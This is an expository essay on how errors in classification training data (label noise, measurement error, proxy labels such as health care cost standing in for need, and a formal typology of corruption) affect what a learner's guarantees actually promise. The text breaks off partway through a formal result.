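# Unchecked Training Data in Classification: What the Learning Problem Leaves Out and Who Should Check

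## What a classification learner assumes about its training data

Classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with sorting cases into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or patients into those with and without a condition. Someone collects past cases whose categories are already recorded and passes them to an algorithm called the learner, usually a function in a software library. These cases form the training set, a table with one row per case. Each row holds the case's features (measurements or other descriptions) and its label (its category). The learner outputs a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any new case with the same kind of features.

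Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from a table of training data will do well on cases outside the table. It began in Russia in the 1960s, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), and it supplies the standard guarantees for learners. The theory starts from a finished table, but the data in it may already be wrong: a meter reads high, somebody enters a value in the wrong unit, a clerk ticks the wrong box, or occasionally someone tampers with rows on purpose. How useful a guarantee is for such a table depends on exactly how the learning problem is stated.

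### The formal problem

In an invented population, true fasting blood glucose follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and a standard deviation of 20. A person is defined as having the condition exactly when their true value is 126 or more. This cut-off is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so about 9.7 per cent of people have the condition. Anyone who knew the definition would need no learner, but the caller, meaning the person or team that passes the training set to the learner, does not know it. The caller has only a table of 10,000 people, each with a glucose reading and a label.

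The formal problem consists of a feature space, here all possible glucose readings, a label set, here 1 for "has the condition" and 0 for "does not", and a probability distribution D over pairs of reading and label. Each row of the table is an independent draw from D. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that D can have any shape, that it stays the same over time, and that the learner can learn about it only from the rows. Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. They consider it safe for a large collection of handwritten digits from many writers, but say it fails in drug discovery, because chemists hand-pick the compounds they test.

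The caller fixes a class H of candidate classifiers before looking at the data. For glucose, suppose H contains the 1,000 rules of the form "report the condition if the reading is at least t", with t running from 50.0 to 149.9 in steps of 0.1. Each candidate has a true error, the probability that it gives the wrong label on a fresh draw from D, and a training error, the fraction of rows in the table on which it disagrees with the label. Computing the true error requires knowing D, but computing the training error only requires counting disagreements in the table, so the basic learning method, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate with the fewest.

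Without the restriction to a class H, the method can fail badly. In their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David describe a classifier that memorises the training set and answers 0 for everything else. Its training error is zero, but in their example, where half of all cases truly carry the label 1, its true error is one half. They also prove that no learner succeeds on every problem: for any learner, and any training set smaller than half the feature space, there is a distribution on which the learner has at least a one in seven chance of a true error of one eighth or more, even though some other learner would handle that distribution easily. So the caller already contributes a judgement from outside the table about which rules are worth considering.

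### What the guarantee promises

For a single candidate chosen in advance, the training error is an average of independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with m rows, the probability that training error and true error differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). This bound does not directly cover the candidate the learner picks because, as Sutherland (2025) points out in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, that choice depends on all the rows at once, so the chosen candidate's errors on those rows are no longer independent of each other.

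The remedy is to ask for more. Bound the probability that *any* candidate in H strays by more than ε, and the winner comes along with the rest. The probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives 2|H|·exp(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of candidates. Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε:

gap ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) )

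With 1,000 candidate thresholds, 10,000 rows and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000), about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.023. So with probability at least 95 per cent, all 1,000 thresholds have a training error within about 2.3 percentage points of their true error.

The chosen threshold's true error is at most 2.3 points above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best candidate in H, which is at most 2.3 points above that candidate's true error. The learner therefore returns a rule at most about 4.6 points worse than the best one in H. (Sutherland counts slightly fewer bad events and gets 4.5.) The 2.3-point margin would rise only to about 2.5 with ten times as many candidates, and would halve with four times as many rows.

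The same arithmetic is nearly useless for large models. For a neural network that takes up 100 megabytes, Sutherland calculates that the bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only one half, a result within 20 percentage points of the best. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reports a wider doubt that the theory can explain why deep networks generalise at all. But the square-root bound is a worst case over all distributions. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) includes a proof that, for any finite class and a fixed distribution, minimising training error approaches the best candidate exponentially fast as rows accumulate. A faster rate does not change the learner's target, which is the best candidate for D, the distribution that produced the rows.

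### With and without a perfect labelling function

Textbooks usually start with a stricter version of the problem, in which a fixed function f produces every label from the features and some candidate in H has zero true error. This difference matters here because only the stricter version contains anything one could call the right answer. The glucose example fits as long as the readings and labels are correct, because f is "126 or more" and the threshold 126.0 is in the class. The guarantee is then much stronger. With probability 1 − δ, any candidate with no training errors has a true error of at most ln(|H|/δ)/m, which is about 0.1 percentage points for the same numbers. The assumptions of this version rule out wrong labels.

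The agnostic version drops f. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David motivate it with the example of a shopper sorting papayas into tasty and not tasty by colour and softness. Two papayas may match on both and still taste different. The distribution D now covers features and labels jointly, so the same features may have label 1 in some draws and 0 in others. The best possible rule, the Bayes classifier, predicts 1 whenever the probability of label 1 given the features is at least one half, and even this rule will usually make mistakes. The learner is therefore only guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the best candidate in H, however good or bad that candidate is. The 2.3-point calculation applies to this version and holds for every D.

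Because it is so general, the agnostic version can seem to take care of bad data, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf come close to saying that it does. They give two reasons why labels may be random. One is error, as when people sorting emails by hand mark a good message as spam. The other is overlap between the classes. A person 1.80 metres tall may be male or female, so height does not determine the label. They write that it makes no difference to learning which reason applies, since only the probability of each label given the features matters.

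*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) appears to state the opposite, that the standard formulation of binary classification does not take corrupted training labels into account. I think both statements are right, but about different parts of the problem. The formulation allows draws with wrong labels, but it then uses those same labels to judge whether predictions are correct.

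In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's height example, 60 per cent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, so the best rule answers "male" at that height and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The label probabilities would be the same if everyone of that height were male and clerks had miskeyed four entries in ten. The best rule would still answer "male", and its calculated error would still be 40 per cent, but it would be right about every person of that height.

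### The recorded distribution and the clean one

The clean distribution is the one over true features and true labels, and the caller wants a classifier that is accurate on it. The recorded distribution is the one that produced the training rows, including their errors. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), the sample comes from a corrupted distribution, but the goal is still a low error on the clean one. The paper uses "noise" only for uncertainty that the labelling process adds beyond any overlap between the classes. The standard problem has a single distribution D, which both generates the rows and defines the classifier's error. When the clean and recorded distributions differ, the standard guarantee applies to error on the recorded one.

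Suppose that the laboratory in the glucose example measures everyone perfectly but labels from an outdated sheet, which puts the cut-off at 120. The recorded labels then follow a labelling function exactly, but it is the wrong function. With 10,000 rows there are about twelve people in each tenth of a unit near 120, so the learner will almost certainly return the threshold 120.0, with no training errors. This threshold has zero error on the recorded distribution, but on the clean distribution it misclassifies everyone whose glucose lies between 120 and 126. These people do not have the condition, and they make up 6.2 per cent of the population and 39 per cent of those flagged. The guarantee is still true, since all its assumptions hold, and a million rows would only make the learner more likely to return a threshold of 120.

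When the features are right and only labels are wrong, a simple inequality connects the two errors:

clean error ≤ recorded error + share of cases whose recorded label is wrong

When a classifier errs on a case, it either disagrees with the recorded label or agrees with a recorded label that is wrong. Its error is therefore at most its disagreement with the recorded labels plus the error in those labels. In the example the two sides are equal, because the disagreement is zero and both the classifier's error and the label error are 6.2. The guarantee controls only the disagreement, and the label error can't be determined from the table.

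A better learner could not recover the true cut-off from the table either. Sterkenburg defines a learning method as a function from samples to classifiers, and a function returns the same output for the same input. Suppose two clinics have identical tables, but the true cut-off is 120 in the first, where the labels are correct, and 126 in the second. Any deterministic learner returns the same classifier for both, and the returned rule, 120.0, is perfect in the first clinic and wrong for 6.2 per cent of people in the second. Telling the clinics apart requires information from outside the table, such as the labelling protocol, a second measurement or a known error rate. The corrections in the research literature also need such information. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* describes one that works if the user knows how heavily each class is contaminated and how common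 the classes are in future cases.

Relaxing the sampling assumption does not by itself protect against wrong labels. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an online essay, notes that the usual guarantees lapse when new cases come from a different distribution. It then describes online learning, in which the algorithm predicts one case at a time and receives the label afterwards, and an adversary may choose the labels. For some concept classes, the total number of mistakes can still be bounded. But a mistake there means a disagreement with the label that arrives, so if a laboratory kept using the wrong sheet to label cases, an algorithm that matched those labels would score very well.

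Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, write that the assumption of one shared distribution for training and testing is "rarely, if ever, true". This is a judgement in support of their research programme, not a measured frequency, and a small difference between the two distributions may do no harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, worry about a harder case, in which nobody can find out which distribution the samples came from. They count this as a kind of uncertainty that minimising average error does not address, and the usual techniques for adjusting to a changed distribution are then unavailable.

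*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) raises the practical question of whether a buyer of data should prefer a given number of clean rows to a larger number of noisy ones. The standard bound cannot settle this, because m is the number of rows, regardless of their quality.

### The parties and the claim

Five parties are involved in or affected by the learner's use. The data producer measured, labelled or assembled the data; in the example, this is the laboratory with the outdated sheet. The library maker wrote and published the learner, perhaps with a few automatic checks on its input, and has never seen this table. The caller, say an analyst at a hospital, passes the table to the learner. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished classifier on real cases, such as a chain of clinics. The fifth party is the person classified, who receives a wrong result at 122 mg/dL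 and had no part in any of these steps. One organisation can fill several roles; a hospital that labels its own data, trains its own classifier and uses it on its own patients is producer, caller and deployer.

The division of labour may explain some of the neglect. *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) describes a learning problem as three components: a loss function (the rule for scoring mistakes), a class of models and a distribution. It observes that engineers and researchers have put less effort into data than into the other two, given that they often process data that somebody else collected. The analyst who has the table may never have seen the sheet, and the laboratory, which knows which sheet it used, may never hear of the classifier.

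The word "validation" covers two different activities, and a classifier can pass the first even when its training labels are faulty. The first uses a validation set, a portion of the data that the caller holds back to compare candidate classifiers. If the analyst holds back 2,000 of the laboratory's rows, the threshold 120.0 will agree with essentially all of them, since they carry the same faulty labels. Only the second activity, data validation, could have exposed the outdated sheet. It means checking the data before using them, for instance by asking the laboratory for its cut-off or relabelling a sample of rows independently.

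It is easy to go from here to blaming the analyst, on the grounds that whoever passes a training set to a learner without first checking the data is responsible for the mistakes that errors in those data cause the classifier to make. Nobody appears to have published the full argument for this conclusion, so the wording above is a reconstruction.

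## Measurement error and proxy labels

Before an analyst can check a column of data for errors, somebody has to decide what the column should contain. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the quantity someone intends to measure the measurand. In the glucose example, the measurand is a person's blood glucose after a night without food. Suppose someone whose fasting glucose is 100 mg/dL has a reading of 140 an hour after breakfast. The reading may accurately measure their glucose at that moment, but it is 40 mg/dL too high as a record of fasting glucose. Measurement error is the recorded value minus the true value of the measurand, so it depends on which quantity the caller wants.

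Even height requires decisions of this sort. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, ask whether a person's hair or shoes should count, and note that sitting height may matter more for somebody who uses a wheelchair. They then write each measurement as a sum:

recorded value = true value + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of repeated height measurements approaches the true height as their number grows. This assumption fails for the heights people report on dating websites. According to a study Jacobs and Wallach cite, both men and women exaggerate their height on these sites, but men do so more often and by a larger amount.

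### Kinds of error

Random error changes unpredictably from one reading to the next, as when a glucose meter's readings scatter by 10 mg/dL around the true value. Systematic error follows a pattern, as when a badly calibrated meter reads 5 mg/dL too high every time. Averaging four readings halves the typical random error but does not reduce the systematic error. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a paper on research into workplace and environmental exposures, attributes random error to chance processes such as fluctuating instruments, and systematic error to shortcomings in a study's design, data collection or analysis. It also counts chance differences between a sample and its population as random error, but learning theory's bounds already account for those differences.

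Systematic error can enter when software processes correct measurements. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey found a seasonal hole in the ozone layer that did not appear in NASA's data. According to a Google guide for machine-learning developers, NASA's software discarded the very low readings as nonsense because its designers had assumed that ozone could never fall below a certain level. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar fault that Human Rights Watch had reported in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window. The system would then treat £2,000 as the monthly wage and reduce the benefit, although both payment records were correct.

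Statisticians also distinguish classical error, in which recorded values scatter around the true one, from Berkson error, in which true values scatter around the recorded one. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* traces classical error to imprecise devices, and Berkson error to giving every member of a group the same approximate value, usually the group's average. Studies of past workplace exposure often do this with a job exposure matrix, as *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* explains. Every welder in such a study might get the same figure for metal fumes, although some inhaled more than others.

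The distinction affects which rule is best. Suppose a clinic records only the average glucose for each patient's age group, and true values scatter evenly around it. Among patients with a recorded value of 126, half have a true value of 126 or more, so 126 is still the best cut-off. Classical error moves the best cut-off, as the calculation below shows.

Error can also depend on the label. In 1993 Edward Giovannucci asked women about their past diets and compared their answers with what they had reported before any of them was diagnosed with cancer. According to Google's guide, women without cancer recalled their diets accurately, but women with breast cancer reported eating more fat than they had originally reported. A classifier trained on the later answers would overrate fat intake as a sign of cancer. The people it was then used to classify would answer before any diagnosis, so their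 answers would not contain this exaggeration.

Error that varies by group can have the same effect if the label is also more common in some groups. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, so their readings have differed systematically between racial groups.

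### How noise moves the best cut-off

Suppose that a reference laboratory has labelled all 10,000 people in the glucose table correctly, but the readings in the feature column come from a cheap meter. Its error is classical and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The reliability ratio is the share of the variation in the readings that comes from real differences between people:

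reliability = var(true) / (var(true) + var(error)) = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

High readings on this meter tend to be too high. Far more people have a true value somewhat below 132.5 than somewhat above it, so a reading of 132.5 is more often a lower value that the error has pushed up. About three in four people with that reading have a true value below it. With normal distributions, the average true value among people with reading w is

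100 + 0.8 × (w − 100)

For a reading of 132.5 this comes to exactly 126. The true values of people with this reading scatter evenly around 126, so half of them have the condition. That share rises with the reading, so the best cut-off on this meter is 132.5. With enough rows, the learner will return a cut-off close to it.

The cut-off of 132.5 is right for new patients if their readings come from the same kind of meter. It misclassifies 5.9 per cent of people, compared with 7.1 per cent for a cut-off of 126 on the same readings. But if the clinic buys a precise instrument and keeps the 132.5 cut-off, it will miss everyone whose true value lies between 126 and 132.5, about 46 per cent of those with the condition.

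| Readings in the training set | Cut-off learned | Errors when new readings are precise | Errors when new readings are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 126.0 | 0% | 7.1% |
| Noisy | 132.5 | 4.5% | 5.9% |

With the 132.5 rule, the better instrument reduces total errors from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent because the false alarms disappear. But the share of sick people the rule misses rises slightly, from 43 to 46 per cent, and the clinic could have had no errors at all.

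The bottom right-hand figure, 5.9 per cent, is the error rate that results from using a poor meter on new patients, and no training set could lower it. Measurement error in the training readings raises that rate mainly when new readings have a different error. It also slows learning somewhat, because no cut-off fits the table perfectly and only the weaker bound applies, with a margin of 2.3 percentage points. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) also treat noise in physical measurements and a mismatch between the sample and the conditions of use as separate problems in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*.

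A constant error behaves similarly. If the training readings are all 5 too high, the learner returns 131.0, which is perfect as long as the clinic uses that meter. Once a technician recalibrates it, the rule misses 37 per cent of people with the condition.

Measurement error that depends on the label is worse, because it can't follow the same pattern when the classifier is in use and nobody knows the label yet. Suppose the hospital measured people with the condition on a ward meter that reads 10 too high, and everybody else on an accurate one. The table would have no readings between 126 and 136, and every cut-off from 126.0 to 136.0 would fit the training data without error. A learner that used the midpoint, 131.0, would miss 37 per cent of new patients with the condition if they were measured on the accurate meter.

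The number of wrong entries in a table is a poor guide to the harm they do. Suppose the laboratory had computed the labels from the cheap meter's readings, using the correct cut-off of 126. About 7.1 per cent of the labels would be wrong, but the learner would still return 126.0, since that cut-off fits those labels perfectly. On a precise instrument, that rule would make no mistakes. The table with correct labels gave a rule that misses nearly half of the sick people on the precise instrument.

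Much of the measurement-error literature is instead about estimating how strongly a true exposure affects an outcome. Noise in the measured exposure harms that estimate even if the noise never changes. In a linear relationship, a one-unit increase on the cheap meter goes with only 0.8 of the change in outcome that a one-unit increase in true exposure brings. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) summarises the standard view that error in such a variable at best weakens the estimated effect and at worst distorts it in ways that are hard to predict. Someone who only wants to classify patients from the same meter does not need to correct for this error.

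A clinic that changes its instrument needs to correct for measurement error, and a single column of readings does not contain enough information to do so. In the glucose example, the variance of 500 could consist of 400 from real differences and 100 from error, or of real differences alone. Nutrition researchers face the same difficulty with what people say they eat. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that they usually repeat the measurement on some participants if they assume that the error is random. Two readings of the same person differ only through error, so if the error variance is 100, the variance of the difference would be 200. Repeating the measurement does not reveal systematic error, such as a meter that always reads high. For that, the researchers need a reference instrument, which may itself be imperfect. Their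 most popular correction, linear regression calibration, replaces each reading with an estimate of the true value. In the glucose example, it turns 132.5 back into 126, the right cut-off for the new instrument.

### Accurate records of the wrong quantity

A cheap glucose meter may be inaccurate, but it measures the quantity of interest. Often nobody can measure that quantity directly, or doing so would take too long, so the training data contains a related quantity, called a proxy label. Google's guide compares proxy labels in machine learning with surrogate endpoints in drug trials. Researchers who can't wait to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks may check whether it lowers cholesterol, assuming that lower cholesterol leads to fewer heart attacks.

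Jacobs and Wallach use the social scientists' term "construct" for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. A researcher might use income as a proxy for it, which assumes that the two have some fixed relationship, the simplest being that they are equal. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an artist with great wealth and a low income, whose status the proxy would understate even if the income were recorded correctly.

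Repeating the measurement would not expose the problem. Jacobs and Wallach call agreement between measurements at different times test–retest reliability, and treat a lack of it as a warning. They cite a model meant to measure teachers' effectiveness, which gave Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But a correct income figure is just as correct the second time, and its reliability ratio may be close to 1. The question about income is its construct validity, or how well it captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as always a matter of degree.

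### Health care cost as a proxy for need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind. The researchers had the patients' medical records, along with the algorithm's inputs, predictions and training objective, which outsiders can rarely see.

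Their main sample came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm produced a risk score from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, which in effect turned the score into a classifier. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered them for the programme. The label was each patient's total medical expenditure in the following year.

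The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

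Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggested several reasons, including barriers such as transport and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

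They also trained three new predictors on the same patients, changing only the label, and compared the 3 per cent of patients that each scored highest. With total cost as the label, 14.1 per cent of that group were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent with avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 per cent with the number of active chronic conditions. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was less able to identify high-cost patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, against 16.5 per cent for the predictor trained on total cost.

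Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the label caused the gap, since the researchers varied the label and kept the training method fixed. The size of the gap is less certain, because the number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients have less access to care, the count may understate how much sicker they were. The blood tests and blood pressure readings help because they do not rely on a diagnosis, although they exist only for patients who were tested.

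The algorithm's manufacturer replicated the result on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country, among whom Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and in 2019 an improved label was planned for the product but not yet in use.

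### Whether a validity check would have caught it

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. They apply several to the cost label and illustrate the rest with different measurements.

| Aspect | Question | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Measured by income, a chief executive's status differs from a barista's, as expected |
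| Content validity | Do they cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Costs reflect access to care as well as health |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with established measures? | A teacher received a low score despite excellent reviews |
| Discriminant validity | Do they pick up some other construct? | Predicted cost was strongly related to race |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
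| Hypothesis validity | Do they support known findings? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but wealthy students are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | The care programme enrols too few Black patients |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more sceptical of such checks. It says that a conventional evaluation of construct or predictive validity would have approved cost as a well-measured indicator of use (how much care patients receive) and cleared the model. That may be true if cost is meant to measure use. But the programme was meant for patients with the greatest need, and cost does badly as a measure of need on at least four of the seven aspects. The hospital study in effect tested predictive validity when it compared scores with illness, and cost failed that test.

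The disagreement seems to depend on which construct the evaluator specifies at the start, and in practice evaluators have specified the wrong one. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one in their study, by how accurately each predicted cost.

### Later work on the cost label

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined the case using synthetic data that the original researchers had released, built to resemble the hospital's. They asked whether a model that must learn from cost should use all the available information. They compared a model with 150 predictors to one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. They trained both models to predict future cost, then tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model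 identified more of these patients, whatever the number of places in the programme, and also selected more Black patients.

One of their theorems explains how extra features can do harm. Take patients who are alike on the features that both models use. The extra features make the larger model's predictions vary among these patients. Let V be the average variance that this adds, and C the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome, here need. Going from the smaller model to the larger one then changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

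V − 2C

If the label is the true outcome, C equals V, and the extra features reduce the error by V. With a proxy label, C can be smaller than V, and the features increase the error once C falls below half of V. In the cost example, past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who has access to care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also discuss arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences. They may therefore be less likely to offend again, but they are more likely to be arrested again. A model given the neighbourhood will predict arrests better but may predict crime worse. This problem does not arise if the proxy equals the true outcome plus independent random noise, in which case more information helps as usual.

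*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for finding labels that are distorted for one group. The paper tests it on the cost example, using 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, and reports that it can identify the least biased of three candidate labels even in small samples. Those candidates (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) were already in the data. The method helps a team choose between labels, but somebody still has to think of the alternatives and collect them.

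The comparison that exposed the problem has also become a general standard. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, which covers health care algorithms, calls an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. By that definition, an algorithm can predict its recorded label perfectly and still be biased.

### An error in the data or a badly chosen problem

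There are good reasons to call a proxy label an error in the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues define label bias as systematic measurement error in the outcome, and the paper on cardiovascular medicine classes inadequate proxies as a form of measurement bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade text, defines measurement error as the difference between an observed score and the concept it is supposed to represent, which also covers proxy labels. In the formal account, if the clean distribution has need as its label and the recorded one has cost, the two differ, just as they do when a laboratory uses an outdated cut-off. The remedy that Obermeyer and colleagues proposed for the care programme was also a change in the data, with new labels and the same training process.

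The opposing argument is that every entry in the cost column was correct. An insurer could use the same column to forecast next year's spending and find no errors, whereas a glucose reading in the wrong unit is wrong for anyone who wants to know the glucose level. On this view, the mistake was training the model to predict cost. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* accordingly puts label bias in its first stage, model definition and design, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* calls the case a misalignment between target and proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss the choice of label as part of problem formulation, which means turning a vague aim into something that a dataset can predict. They consider cost a reasonable choice, since the programme existed partly to save money, and point out that health has no single precise measure. Without an agreed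 true value, it is hard to say how large the error in any one row would be.

One way to distinguish measurement error from a proxy label is to ask whether the entry is false under its own description. In the laboratory with the outdated sheet, the column is labelled "has the condition", which is false for people between 120 and 126 mg/dL. In the care programme, the column was labelled "cost" and the costs were right, but the developers mistakenly treated cost as need.

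The test gives a less clear answer when the column is named after the construct. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. An entry that is true under that definition can be false for a reader who takes "recidivism" to mean a new crime.

The learner returns the same rule whichever description is right, but the difference matters to whoever has to find the fault. Checking a few dozen of the laboratory's labels against its precise readings and the current cut-off would expose the outdated sheet. But an auditor could compare every row of the cost column with the hospital's invoices and find no mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by looking at the patients' diagnoses and test results instead.

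## Corruption of recorded data

The entries in the cost column were correct, but the cheap meter and the outdated sheet turned true values into wrong ones. Iacovissi and colleagues describe all such changes in one mathematical form, so they can ask which part of the learning problem an error affects, whatever learner the caller uses. They also count a change of loss function or model class as "corruption", but most of their theory deals with changes to the data distribution.

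### A table from true values to recorded ones

The theory's basic tool is the Markov kernel, which gives the probability of each recorded value for every true value. For two labels it is a table of four numbers. Iacovissi and colleagues use this one as an illustration:

| | True label 1 | True label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Recorded as 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each column adds up to 1 because every true label is recorded as some label. Among 1,000 people from the glucose population, 97 have the condition. About 68 of them keep their label of 1, and about 452 of the other 903 wrongly receive a 1. The records therefore list about 520 people as having the condition, of whom 13 per cent actually have it.

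The recorded distribution is P∘κ, where P is the clean distribution and κ is the kernel. The same notation works for measurements. For example, the cheap glucose meter's kernel maps each true value to a normal distribution centred on that value, with a standard deviation of 10.

A kernel for labels can also depend on a feature, such as race. Iacovissi and colleagues model rearrest as a corrupted record of reoffending. They cite surveys in which White Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, though Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. In their hypothetical example, half of each group reoffends. The police miss one in ten Black reoffenders and one in five White ones, and never arrest anyone wrongly. The recorded reoffending rates are therefore 45 per cent for Black people and 40 per cent for White people.

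The recorded data alone do not determine the kernel, just as the glucose table did not determine which cut-off was true. Iacovissi and colleagues therefore assume for most of their analysis that the kernel is known.

### Types of corruption

The theory classifies corruptions by whether the feature or the label changes and by what the recorded value depends on. In a "simple" corruption, the recorded value depends only on the true value of the part that changes. In a "1-dependent" corruption, it depends only on the other part of the row, and in a "2-dependent" corruption, it depends on both.

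| What changes | What the recorded value depends on | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | True feature | Simple | A cheap meter scatters readings around the true value |
| Feature | True label | 1-dependent | A clinic loses its readings and enters a typical value for each diagnosis |
| Feature | Both | 2-dependent | A ward meter reads 10 too high, but only for people with the condition |
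| Label | True label | Simple | A clerk overlooks one case in ten |
| Label | True feature | 1-dependent | A laboratory labels everyone at 120 or above as having the condition |
| Label | Both | 2-dependent | Police miss more reoffending in one group than in another |

A feature corruption and a label corruption can also occur together, in nine possible pairings. Iacovissi and colleagues exclude the two in which both changes depend only on the feature or only on the label. In the remaining seven, which they call one-step corruptions, the feature and the label change at the same time, each according to the true row. If a laboratory computes labels from a cheap meter's readings, the corruption takes two steps, because the label depends on a reading that is already wrong.

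Iacovissi and colleagues prove that their list of one-step corruptions is complete. The typology covers any change from one distribution to another once it includes a further class for kernels that do not split into a feature part and a label part. This second claim is weaker than it sounds, since a kernel may discard the true row and draw a new one from the recorded distribution. The typology is more useful for sorting out names, because researchers have described the same corruption under several names, and some names are very broad. "Concept drift", for example, means only that the distribution changes over time, so it can be a corruption of any type.

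### Why selection bias does not fit

Suppose a hospital keeps the records of everyone with the condition but only a random half of the other records. From 10,000 people, it keeps 968 with the condition and 4,516 without. Every remaining record is correct, but the share with the condition rises from 9.7 to 17.7 per cent.

The classical definition of selection bias describes this by multiplying each true row's probability by a weight, here about 1.82 for people with the condition and 0.91 for the others. These weights can't form a Markov kernel, because each column of a kernel must add up to 1, and these columns would add up to 1.82 and 0.91. They would form a kernel only if every weight were 1, which would mean there was no selection.

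A kernel can map the clean distribution to the recorded one, for instance by turning about 9 per cent of the healthy people's rows into rows of people with the condition. But nobody at the hospital altered a row, so this kernel gives the right distribution and a false account of how it arose. Iacovissi and colleagues point out that a second definition, based on a variable that records whether a row was included, does have a Markov form. The book chapter that contains both definitions wrongly treats them as interchangeable.

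*A Theory of Data Corruption*, a short summary of the project, names one other well-known exception, "mutually contaminated distributions". In that model each recorded class is a mixture of true classes, so the group recorded as sick might be 80 per cent sick and 20 per cent healthy. The model describes how true labels are distributed within each recorded class, whereas a kernel describes how true labels become recorded ones.

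### What changes for the learner

A classifier's average loss on corrupted data equals the average, over the clean data, of the loss it would incur on each true row on average after corruption. The main result rests on this equality.

Write ℓ for the loss function and ℓ∘H for the losses of all the candidates in H. Let λ be a kernel that changes only labels and τ one that changes only features. The symbol ≡ means that the best achievable average loss is the same on both sides:

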